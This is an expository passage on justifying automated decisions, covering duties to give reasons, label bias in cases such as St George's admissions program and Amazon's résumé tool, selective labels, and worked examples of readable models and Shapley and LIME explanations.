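The case for requiring reasons also has a weakness, because the reasons given may be false. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that her card debt lowered her score. She spends a year paying it off, applies again and is refused again, because the model had actually lowered her score for moving house three times. She would have been better off with no explanation. Informed self-advocacy needs true information, so a right to an explanation doesn't protect applicants if a bank can satisfy it with any plausible story.

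Durán and Jongsma explain how this can happen. Developers often try to explain a black box by adding a second algorithm that produces a heatmap or a decision tree. The picture may be appealing, but the second algorithm can leave out variables that matter, and users understand it no better than the first. Their objection is strongest against accounts of a model's whole reasoning. Felten's test of changing one input and rerunning the model would still show whether she would have passed with two fewer moves.

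However the model works, the bank can also truthfully tell her that it refuses everyone below a certain score, what the score predicts and how often the score is wrong. Buijsman thinks this information lets people protest against the use of a system as a whole but gives them little help in challenging a single decision. If the bank can't truthfully explain why she scored below the cutoff, a duty to give reasons means it shouldn't refuse her on the score alone.

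A bank may not have to give up any accuracy to comply. Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate, and Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, warns against assuming that a formal trade-off between accuracy and explainability implies a conflict between the underlying values. The bank should at least build a readable model from the same data and compare the results before claiming it had to choose.

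### Decisions that a person can explain

Buijsman would require an explanation of the final decision but not of the AI behind it. This rules out arrangements in which the AI's output is more or less the decision and a person merely checks it. He gives three examples of systems that play a different role in the decision.

In one sepsis project, the AI suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctors' uncertainty, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors can explain their diagnosis entirely from the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged her. Screening took less work and found more cancers. A health insurer automatically paid claims that a model scored highly and sent the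 rest to employees, who judged them without AI help and could give their own reasons for any rejection.

The separation is less complete than it looks. If the sepsis system never suggests a certain test, the doctors may give a clear explanation for a diagnosis based on incomplete evidence. If only the AI flagged a woman, nobody can give her a reason for her recall beyond the screening programme's record, although the follow-up tests soon supply reasons. The insurer's employees have to judge each claim afresh, but they may stop doing so if they come to assume that any claim sent to them has something wrong with it. Even so, these designs use the unexplained output where a mistake leads to a further check or a wrongly paid claim, and a person who loses something gets reasons from somebody who can explain the decision.

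### A working rule

A decision-maker can rely on a track record alone if all of the following are true:

- Somebody eventually learns the right answer, from a source other than the model or past decisions of the same kind.
- The record covers the present version of the system, similar people, and the results after staff acted on its outputs.
- The output leads to a benefit or to a further check. It doesn't lead directly to a refusal, a penalty or a loss.
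- Errors come to light early enough for someone to limit the damage.

If any of these fails, the decision needs reasons that a person can state and defend. It also needs them when the right choice depends on what the affected person values, as with the antibiotics. The record remains necessary in these cases, since good reasons don't excuse a bad system. The rule divides up the uses of a single output:

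| Output | What a good record can justify alone | What also needs reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice routing | Sending the invoice to a department | Nothing, if staff can send it back |
| Sepsis alert | Checking the patient at once | Starting or withholding treatment |
| Loan score | Approving a loan the applicant can afford | Refusing the loan |
| Benefit fraud flag | Asking an officer to examine the claim | Stopping the payment |

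The rule is hardest to apply when a system is much better than any person and nobody can explain it. In medicine, the patient's consent can partly replace an explanation. A doctor can tell her how often the system has been right for people like her, admit that nobody knows why, and let her decide whether to act on its output, much as patients took aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. A benefit claimant doesn't get to decide whether the agency acts on an output, so the agency has to find reasons of its own before it stops her payment.

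## Checking for bias copied from past decisions

In 1979 St George's Hospital Medical School in London mistook agreement with past decisions for accuracy. About 2,000 people applied each year. The school interviewed roughly a quarter of them and made offers to most of those it interviewed, so the first sorting of applications mattered a great deal. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how he and his colleagues did the sorting and wrote a program to imitate them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and make the process more consistent. He adjusted the program until its gradings matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

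In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law, found that the program put women and people with non-European names at a disadvantage, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson's medical journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) reported that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year because of this bias alone. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The penalty for a non-European name could be 15 points, and the penalty for being a woman was three on average.

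The school's administrators took the high agreement as proof that the program could replace the panel. But the panel had been marking down women and people with foreign names, and Franglen had tuned the program to match its gradings, so the program copied the panel's prejudices along with its academic judgement. A program that ignored sex and origin would have matched the panel less well.

The agreement figure was also too insensitive to warn of serious errors. Suppose the program wrongly refused 60 people and gave their interviews to 60 weaker applicants. Its decisions would still match those of a perfectly fair panel for 1,880 of the 2,000 applicants, or 94%, even though about one in eight interviews had gone to the wrong person.

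Any member of staff could have read this program's rules. Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers who reported the school, writes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that a senior committee reviewed the program and saw no problem. In November 1986 he asked an administrator who was entering applications to enter one applicant as a white male, and the program returned a score of 19, which meant an interview. When they changed the same applicant to a non-white female, the score became 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. According to Hansard (1988), the record of Britain's Parliament, the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures.

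### How biased labels get into a model

Franglen's program contained explicit rules about names and birthplaces. A machine-learning model can discriminate in the same way without such rules, even if it isn't given anyone's sex or race. The cause is *label bias*, a systematic gap between the labels and what they are supposed to measure. Label bias is hard to study because researchers rarely have correct labels to compare with the biased ones.

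*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a bias of known size to real data. It takes 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treats those scores as correct. It then raises each man's score and lowers each woman's by a random amount that averages *b* points, and trains models to predict the altered scores.

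The models didn't receive the applicants' gender. They mostly worked from *text embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that summarise a document's content, in this case CVs, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts. But gender could still be predicted from the embeddings. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, a model trained to do this would rank the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time. This measure is called the AUC, and guessing would score 50%.

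To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing the name, pronouns, titles and similar cues. A model's bias is the average score it gives the male versions minus the average score it gives the female versions. It follows this formula:

Model bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × *R*

- **Baseline bias** is the male–female difference that remains when a model learns from the unaltered scores. The estimate was −0.64, so this model favoured the female versions.
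- ***b*** is the average number of points added to men's scores and taken from women's. The altered labels therefore favour men by 2*b*.
- ***R*** is how strongly the inputs reveal gender. It is the average increase in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the male version replaces the female one. The estimate was 0.91, where 0 would mean that the switch made no difference and 1 that it settled the matter.

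If *b* is 1, the model's bias is −0.64 + (2 × 1 × 0.91) = 1.18. The same person would score about 1.2 points higher as a man, on a scale where most applicants get between 10 and 17.

The second term arises because a model that predicts the altered scores has to estimate whether an applicant received the bonus or the penalty. If it puts the probability that the applicant is a man at *p*, its best estimate of the adjustment is *b* × *p* − *b* × (1 − *p*). This is a bonus of 0.91*b* when *p* is 95.5% and a penalty of 0.91*b* when *p* is 4.5%, so changing the cues moves the prediction by 1.82*b*. If the inputs revealed nothing about gender, *p* wouldn't change and neither would the score.

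Isley and colleagues then imagined a school that admits the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As *b* rose to 2.5, the share of women among those admitted fell almost to zero. The admitted class also had lower original scores, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

The formula also shows how biased labels can pass a test. When *b* is about 0.35, the second term is 0.64 and cancels the baseline. The male and female versions then score the same on average, although the labels favour men by 0.7 points. The baseline estimate has a margin of 0.56 either way, so the cancelling value of *b* could be from about 0.04 to 0.66.

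Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern in seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and skin disease. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then measured how much less often the model recognised deserving people in that group than in the other. In an income dataset whose other inputs revealed gender well (an AUC of 93%), the gap grew from 8 to 21 percentage points when they changed a fifth of the women's favourable labels, and to 55 points when they changed all of them. In an employment dataset that revealed ethnicity only weakly (68%), changing all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels widened the gap only from 5 to 9 points, but the model became stricter with both groups. When a model can't tell who belongs to the disadvantaged group, biased labels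 still harm people in both groups.

Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group doesn't help if its labels are wrong. When the researchers changed a fifth of the labels, the gap was slightly smaller in six of eight comparisons if they left the group out of the training data, though most of these differences were within the range of chance.

### Four attempts at a remedy

Isley and colleagues first tried removing the gender cues by replacing names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". This makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the measured bias has to be zero. But models could still predict gender from the redacted files with an AUC of 81.3%, which means they could still reproduce the bias in the labels. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, that removing names and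 pronouns from applications for teaching jobs in Texas had little effect on the differences in selection rates between groups. Applicants may still reveal their gender or ethnicity, for example by mentioning a job that mostly women do or by writing in a dialect that suggests their ethnicity.

*Orthogonalization* adjusts the embeddings to remove their correlation with gender. If it worked completely, the school would admit men and women in the proportions in which they applied, even if one group was better qualified. In the experiment, it left a moderate bias and chose a weaker class than the best method did. The researchers warn that American courts might treat it as illegal gender balancing.

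With *marginalization*, the model scores each application once as a man's and once as a woman's, then takes a weighted average. This also guarantees a bias of zero, but it put women at a disadvantage because the embeddings had missed some qualifications that were more common among women. The model had used gender as a rough substitute for those qualifications, and averaging removed the substitute without supplying the missing information. As a result, the school would have admitted too few women. The officers don't seem to have favoured women. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

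Choosing the inputs by hand worked best. The researchers and the admissions staff drew up a rubric of 396 things that matter in an application, such as calculus grades, years of work in different sectors and the strength of each recommendation. A language model scored every application on each one, and the prediction used these scores instead of the embeddings. These *rubric embeddings* predicted gender poorly, with an AUC of 61.7%. The resulting models showed almost no bias however large *b* was, and selected the strongest and most gender-balanced classes.

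When the researchers combined the rubric with the text embeddings, the models predicted the biased labels better and the original scores worse. A developer who had only the biased labels would have seen accuracy improve and chosen the worse model. Franglen could not have detected this problem either, because he tested his program against the same panel he had copied.

The experiment favored the rubric, though, because the rubric grew out of the officers' own scoring guide and the experiment treated the officers' scores as the truth. The researchers got similar results when they used first-year grades instead, but only enrolled students have those. The bias they added was also simpler than most real prejudice. It lowered every woman's score by the same amount on average, whereas a real panel might mark down only women who mention children.

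In another test, the researchers added a bonus for business, economics and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. The rubric models still treated the male and female versions alike. But the rubric included degree subjects, so these models learned to overvalue the favoured ones. As the bonus grew, they chose weaker classes and eventually did worse than the models based on text embeddings. Even when a rubric stops a model from penalising women for their gender, the model can still learn from the labels to give a legitimate qualification too much weight.

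### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon began building a tool in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, using interviews with five people who knew the project. The team trained 500 models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed".

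Amazon edited the models to ignore the particular terms it had found, but the models could still discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

People usually explain the penalty as prejudice copied from past hiring. Isley and colleagues suggest it could also arise because the models lacked information relevant to the job. Suppose that good engineers tend to have years of experience with a certain kind of software, that more of the male applicants had it, and that résumés rarely mentioned it. Even a model trained on fair hiring decisions would then learn to treat "women's" as a sign that the experience was missing. The admissions models had a baseline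 bias for a similar reason, though it favoured women, and it almost disappeared when the researchers added the missing information.

Nobody outside Amazon can tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Either way, the chess captain who has the experience loses marks for an irrelevant word, so the company couldn't have used her score to justify rejecting her. If the labels are biased, the company needs better ones, but if information is missing, it should ask every applicant about the experience, which ought to shrink the penalty.

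### Carrying out the check

A decision-maker should start by asking who made the labels, when, and what they could see about each applicant. Even a label that records an event instead of someone's judgement can be a poor *proxy* (a measurable stand-in for what matters), as when a hospital uses the cost of past treatment to represent medical need. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. The attendance records may be accurate, but the definition disadvantages people who can't afford to live near the office.

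The next step is to run paired applications that differ only in cues about the group, as Collier did in 1986. Real files are the best starting point. Gaebler and colleagues replaced each applicant's name, pronouns, title and college, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Then they had the language models they were testing classify each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the result matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a tester can't tell whether a model is fair or failed to detect the cues.

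When applicants are compared in pairs and each gets a yes or no, only the pairs with two different answers show a bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave a 2023 language model 24,024 pairs of job applicants, one with a typically white American name and the other with a typically black American name. The model treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, choosing only the one with the white name in 953 and only the one with the black name in 443. It therefore chose applicants with white names 510 more times, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The newer models in the study showed either no clear gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

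A small test could easily miss a gap of this size. With 300 pairs, an employer should expect about 17 split decisions, perhaps 12 one way and 5 the other. Chance alone would produce a result at least that uneven about one time in seven. The employer would need around 600 pairs to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

An organisation can also give paired applications to the people who made the labels. *Beyond unconscious bias* (Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel, 2025) describes a British experiment in which two researchers sent matched CVs for 23 junior hospital posts, one under an English name and one under an Asian name. Six hospitals shortlisted both candidates, eleven neither, and six only the candidate with the English name. None shortlisted only the candidate with the Asian name. If names made no difference, all six split decisions would go the same way only about one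 time in 32. The police arrested the researchers for making false applications, a risk an employer avoids by testing its own staff.

Paired tests can't show whether the criteria deserve their weight. To check that, the organisation needs evidence of merit that doesn't come from the model or the people it copied. St George's had such evidence in its applicants' exam results. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, the system that fills leftover places after the exam results come out, compared with 11% of its Caucasian students. Many of the non-Caucasian students had earned the grades without getting an offer beforehand, which suggests that the school had underrated them, even though it had a larger share of students with non-European names (12%) than another London medical school (5%).

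An organisation with no such standard can use a rough screen that Ceccon and colleagues propose. It checks whether the model is worse at telling good cases from bad ones in one group than in another. If it is, that is a reason to inspect the labels, though the difference may have other causes.

The results are more informative together. The interpretations below are the author's own and assume that each test was large enough to detect a gap that matters.

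| Paired test of the model | Paired test of the people | Independent standard | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Group does better than its scores predict | The model copied the people's bias |
| Gap | No gap | Either result | The model lacks relevant information and uses group cues instead |
| No gap | Gap | Group does better than its scores predict | The bias is reaching the model through cues the test didn't change, or another bias is cancelling it |
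| No gap | No gap | Group does better than its scores predict | The people and the model both give some criterion the wrong weight |

Some gap between groups will often remain, and the organisation should record its size, the criterion that accounts for it and the evidence that this criterion matters. If fewer women than men pass because fewer have studied calculus, the record should include evidence that students without calculus struggle on the course. Showing that the criterion helps predict the model's training labels isn't enough, because if those labels are biased, criteria that reflect the bias will also help predict them.

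The organisation should also ask whether it could measure the criterion directly. Lowry and Macpherson accepted that doctors need good English, and a medical school might have given this as a reason for marking down foreign names. It would have been a poor excuse at St George's, because the program handled only applicants who had used the standard British form, who would all have had good English. If the school doubted an applicant's English, it could have given them a language test.

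## Finding errors that the accuracy figure hides

A model can copy past decision-makers' other mistakes as well as their bias against a group. The same people usually label the held-back test cases, so the test answers contain the same kinds of mistake as the training answers.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease. Doctors diagnosed 900 of the 1,000, missed the other 100 (10%) and wrongly diagnosed nobody. One model copies the doctors' diagnoses perfectly, and another is always right.

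| Measure | Model that copies the doctors | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the doctors' records | 100% | 99% |
| Apparent false alarms | 0 | 100 |
| True accuracy | 99% | 100% |
| Sick patients missed | 100 | 0 |

The hospital can calculate only the first two rows, so it would choose the worse model. It would count the 100 patients whom the doctors missed and the better model caught as false alarms.

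Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by leaving the test data unaltered. A hospital's records already contain mistakes when it receives them, so it has no clean data to set aside for testing.

A language model can also copy past mistakes without training on them if it looks up similar cases before deciding a new one. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), four of the seven models tested leaned towards the recorded decisions. Changing three past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The effect was still 22 points when the instructions included a warning that the records might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria.

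### A label that measures the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%.

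The software didn't use race. Its maker had trained it to predict medical costs, and it passed an obvious test of fairness because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the hospital was using the score to find people who were ill. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they received less care, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have underestimated how ill they were. Removing the gap in health at the cut-off would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

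Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The patients picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the cost model, so a developer who measured success by cost would have rejected the chronic-conditions model.

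Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Using a new label that combined health with cost reduced the bias in that data by 84%.

The count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it misses undiagnosed conditions. Blood pressure and laboratory results showed the same pattern, which strengthens the finding.

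### Outcomes that nobody observed

An American judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant would do if released before trial. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because past decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning a known outcome.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 80, and four of them commit a crime. The judge jails the other 20 after watching them threaten people in court, which no one records, and ten of them would have committed a crime. The data show a crime rate of 5% for such files, when the true rate is 14%. The held-back cases also show 5%, so a model that predicts 5% passes its test. (These figures are invented too.)

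*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets round the problem that nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. It uses the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. If a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, researchers can let an algorithm pick 100 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 900. They know what all 900 did, so they can compare crime among the remaining 800 with crime among the strict judge's 800. In one of the study's simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. This kind of comparison can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

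*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, a judge's unrecorded information can leave researchers with a range of possible results instead of a single figure. Judges may not use such information well, though. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. Even so, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan concluded in a later bail study that fully replacing judges with an algorithm has "ambiguous effects" that depend on the policymaker's objective.

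*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists the same gap in lending, admissions, hiring and healthcare. The gap can persist after a model takes over the decisions if, for example, a lender trains each new version only on people the previous version accepted.

### Past treatment hidden in the data

Even complete and accurate labels can mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often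 than others. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, they gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still decided not to use them on patients because, although it knew how to fix the asthma error, it couldn't see what else the networks had learned. They might, for example, have predicted a lower risk for pregnant women if those women had also received more aggressive care.

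A 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues showed that the worry was reasonable. They trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and it was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared. The model had learned the asthma pattern, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, perhaps for the same reason.

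Testing on held-back patients can't reveal this error, because those patients received the same care. A model scores better on this test if it has learned the pattern, so correcting the error may lower the measured accuracy (Caruana, 2022). The uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without that care.

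### When the recorded answer is the mistake

Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because the answer key contains an error. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, the model's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

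*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists rechecked six published tests. On three of the tests, they examined 152 cases that had counted as model errors and found that only four were the model's fault. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or marking.

On four of the six tests, though, the physicists examined only questions where every attempt had been marked wrong. That approach can't find a wrong answer that matches a wrong answer key. It would also miss all 100 of the copying model's errors in the hospital illustration, because that model always agrees with the records.

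A disagreement between a model and past decisions is therefore a reason to investigate, and it doesn't show which is wrong. Physicists can find out by working through the problem again, but a lender can't do that with a refused loan.

### Tests and their costs

The most direct check is independent re-labelling, in which qualified people judge a sample of cases without seeing the original label or the model's output. They should have better evidence than the original labellers had, such as a more reliable medical test, or they may repeat the same mistakes. The sample should include cases where the model's output matches the original label.

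Estimating how common a rare error is requires a large sample. In the illustration, doctors who re-examined 500 of the 9,100 patients recorded as healthy would expect to find five or six missed cases. If they found five, the total number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 210. Experts are also scarce. Ansari and colleagues had dozens of physicists but covered only 56 of the 70 problems on one test.

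Experts can only estimate outcomes that nobody could observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose potential for recovery is unknown because of decisions about their treatment. It evaluates models separately on the known outcomes and the experts' estimates, so that the estimates are not mistaken for facts.

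A second check compares the AI's outputs with later outcomes instead of past decisions, such as a disease confirmed within a year instead of the first doctor's diagnosis. The organisation has to wait for those outcomes and consider whether treatment changed them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) adds that a good outcome isn't the same as a good decision, because luck also affects outcomes. One default doesn't show that a loan was a mistake, but the default rate among 1,000 similar loans is useful evidence.

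An organisation can learn about the people it normally turns away by deciding a small random sample of their cases without the model. Suppose a lender grants loans to 200 randomly chosen applicants from 10,000 its model would refuse. If 60 default and each default costs €5,000, the lender loses €300,000 before counting interest from the others. In return, it learns that the default rate among refused applicants is probably between 24% and 36%. If the model had predicted 50%, the lender has been refusing many people who would have repaid. Defaults also hurt borrowers, so the loans should be small.

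Caruana and colleagues note that withholding medical care at random is usually unethical. Random checks are easier to justify when they only add scrutiny. For example, a benefits agency can have officers examine 300 randomly chosen claims, regardless of how the fraud model scored them, to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

Breaking results down by subgroup takes little work once the labels exist. It can reveal a failure that the overall figure hides, but the results are only as good as the labels. The hospital software would have passed a comparison of Black and White patients on cost, when the useful comparison was on illness. The pneumonia models would have passed a comparison of deaths among patients with and without asthma, when the useful comparison was of the care they received.

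All these results can go out of date, because a model's performance can change after it enters use. OncoDaily's *Ravi Parikh* (2025) describes a study of this performance drift in a risk algorithm that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses widely. An organisation should track the kinds of cases coming in, the model's outputs and the outcomes, and repeat the other tests when any of them shifts.

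Monitoring can mislead when a model's alerts lead to effective treatment. If a sepsis alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. A later version trained on that record could rate similar patients as low-risk. This would repeat the asthma error, but here the model's own alerts would have prompted the treatment that hid the risk. The hospital should therefore record what staff did after each alert.

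### Which errors an explanation would have exposed

An explanation of the output would have helped much more with some of these errors than with others. The judgements in the table are the author's.

| Error | Would an explanation expose it? | Data that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying doctors' missed diagnoses | Rarely, because the symptoms it cited would look reasonable | Independent diagnoses or later illness |
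| Using cost in place of need | Only if it stated what the model predicts | Illness among patients with the same score |
| Learning only from released defendants | No | Outcomes for similar people whom other judges released |
| Treating asthma as protective | Yes, to a reader who knew how doctors treat asthma | Outcomes for similar patients who received less care |

The cost error shows how an accurate explanation can falsely reassure people. If the explanation had listed a patient's diagnoses, medicines and past bills, these would have looked like a sensible basis for judging need. The hospital would have learned more from one line of documentation stating that the score predicts cost, though it would still have needed health data to measure the harm.

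Explanations are most useful for finding errors that nobody thought to test for. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the 1990s neural network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk. The team didn't know because its readable rules happened not to cover them.

A doctor who sees the asthma error can change asthma from a factor that lowers the risk score to one that raises it, but choosing the size of the increase requires outcomes for asthma patients who didn't get intensive care. The hospital has few such cases and shouldn't withhold care to get more. It can instead keep admitting pneumonia patients with asthma regardless of their score.

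## Producing an explanation and testing whether it is true of the model

The pneumonia team gave up its most accurate models, the neural networks, because nobody could read them to look for faults like the asthma error. An organisation that needs explanations should likewise first try a model simple enough to read. If that loses too much accuracy, it can use a complex model and explain each output afterwards. If those explanations fail the tests described below, it can truthfully explain only the procedure and its record, such as which data the developers used and how often the outputs are wrong. An applicant then learns nothing about her own score, so this is enough only where the track record alone can justify the decision.

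The tests check for *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation describes what actually caused the output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible.

### What a readable model costs

When people can read a model directly, the model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be wrong about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this makes a readable model the right choice when the stakes are high. The alternative Rudin describes is to explain a complex model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, users don't know which explanations to trust.

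An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different factors. ProPublica, a news organisation, built an imitation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The imitation relied on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

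COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age and income. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions more by reading its models, correcting the data and training again.

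Some recent results support this. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable model that adds up separate curves for its inputs had an AUC of 0.843, and the best complex model 0.844. The readable model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the complex one took 19 minutes. The gap in AUC was wider in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where the readable model had 0.900 and the complex one 0.917. That study concludes that a complex model with explanations added afterwards keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the readable model would have shown.

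A readable model can also be much less accurate. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared credit models on 6,517 loan applications. Logistic regression, a simple readable method, wrongly flagged 570 people who went on to repay, while a combination of five complex models wrongly flagged 40. Logistic regression also missed more defaults, 473 against 364. A lender that chose it for its readability would have refused 530 more good applicants than one that used the combination.

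Other readable models can score much higher than logistic regression. Across seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression trailed the best complex model by between 0.015 and 0.616 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the dataset with the largest gap, a decision tree closed most of it, scoring 0.932 against the complex model's 0.974. The tree's size matters, because one with thousands of branches is no easier to read than a neural network. A lender should try several kinds of readable model and, if a gap remains, measure it by the number of people wrongly refused.

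### One applicant and three explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the following formula, where income and debt are in thousands of euros and no income exceeds €60,000. The model and all its figures are invented.

Score = 40 + income − debt × (60 − income) / 10 − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt *interact*, which means the effect of one depends on the other. Each €1,000 of debt subtracts three points for someone who earns €30,000 but only two for someone who earns €40,000.

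An applicant earns €30,000, owes €10,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 40 + 30 − 30 − 10 = 30. The cut-off is 40, so the lender refuses her.

**Shapley values.** A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. Shapley values are shares calculated with a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. The calculation needs a starting point, such as a typical applicant who earns €40,000, owes €5,000 and has missed no payments. That person scores 70, so the shares must add up to the 40-point difference between that score and hers. The method changes the typical applicant's details into hers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each change. The missed payment lowers the score by 10 points in any order, so only the order of income and debt matters.

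| Order | Score at each step | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 70 → 55 → 40 | −15 | −15 |
| Debt, then income | 70 → 60 → 40 | −20 | −10 |
| Average | | −17.5 | −12.5 |

With the 10 points for the missed payment, the shares add up to 40. Income is the main reason. A model with 17 inputs, such as Pratama and Tseng's, has 131,072 combinations of inputs, so SHAP, the usual software, often works from a sample of them. It also starts from a group of past applicants instead of a single typical one.

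**LIME** creates fictional applicants who differ slightly from the real one, scores them with the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to those closest to the real applicant. For example, four fictional applicants could cover every combination of two incomes, €29,000 and €31,000, and two debts, €9,000 and €11,000. If the two with the higher income average 32 points and the two with the lower income average 28, each extra €1,000 of income adds two points. If the two with the higher debt average 27 and the other two average 33, each extra €1,000 of debt lowers the score by three.

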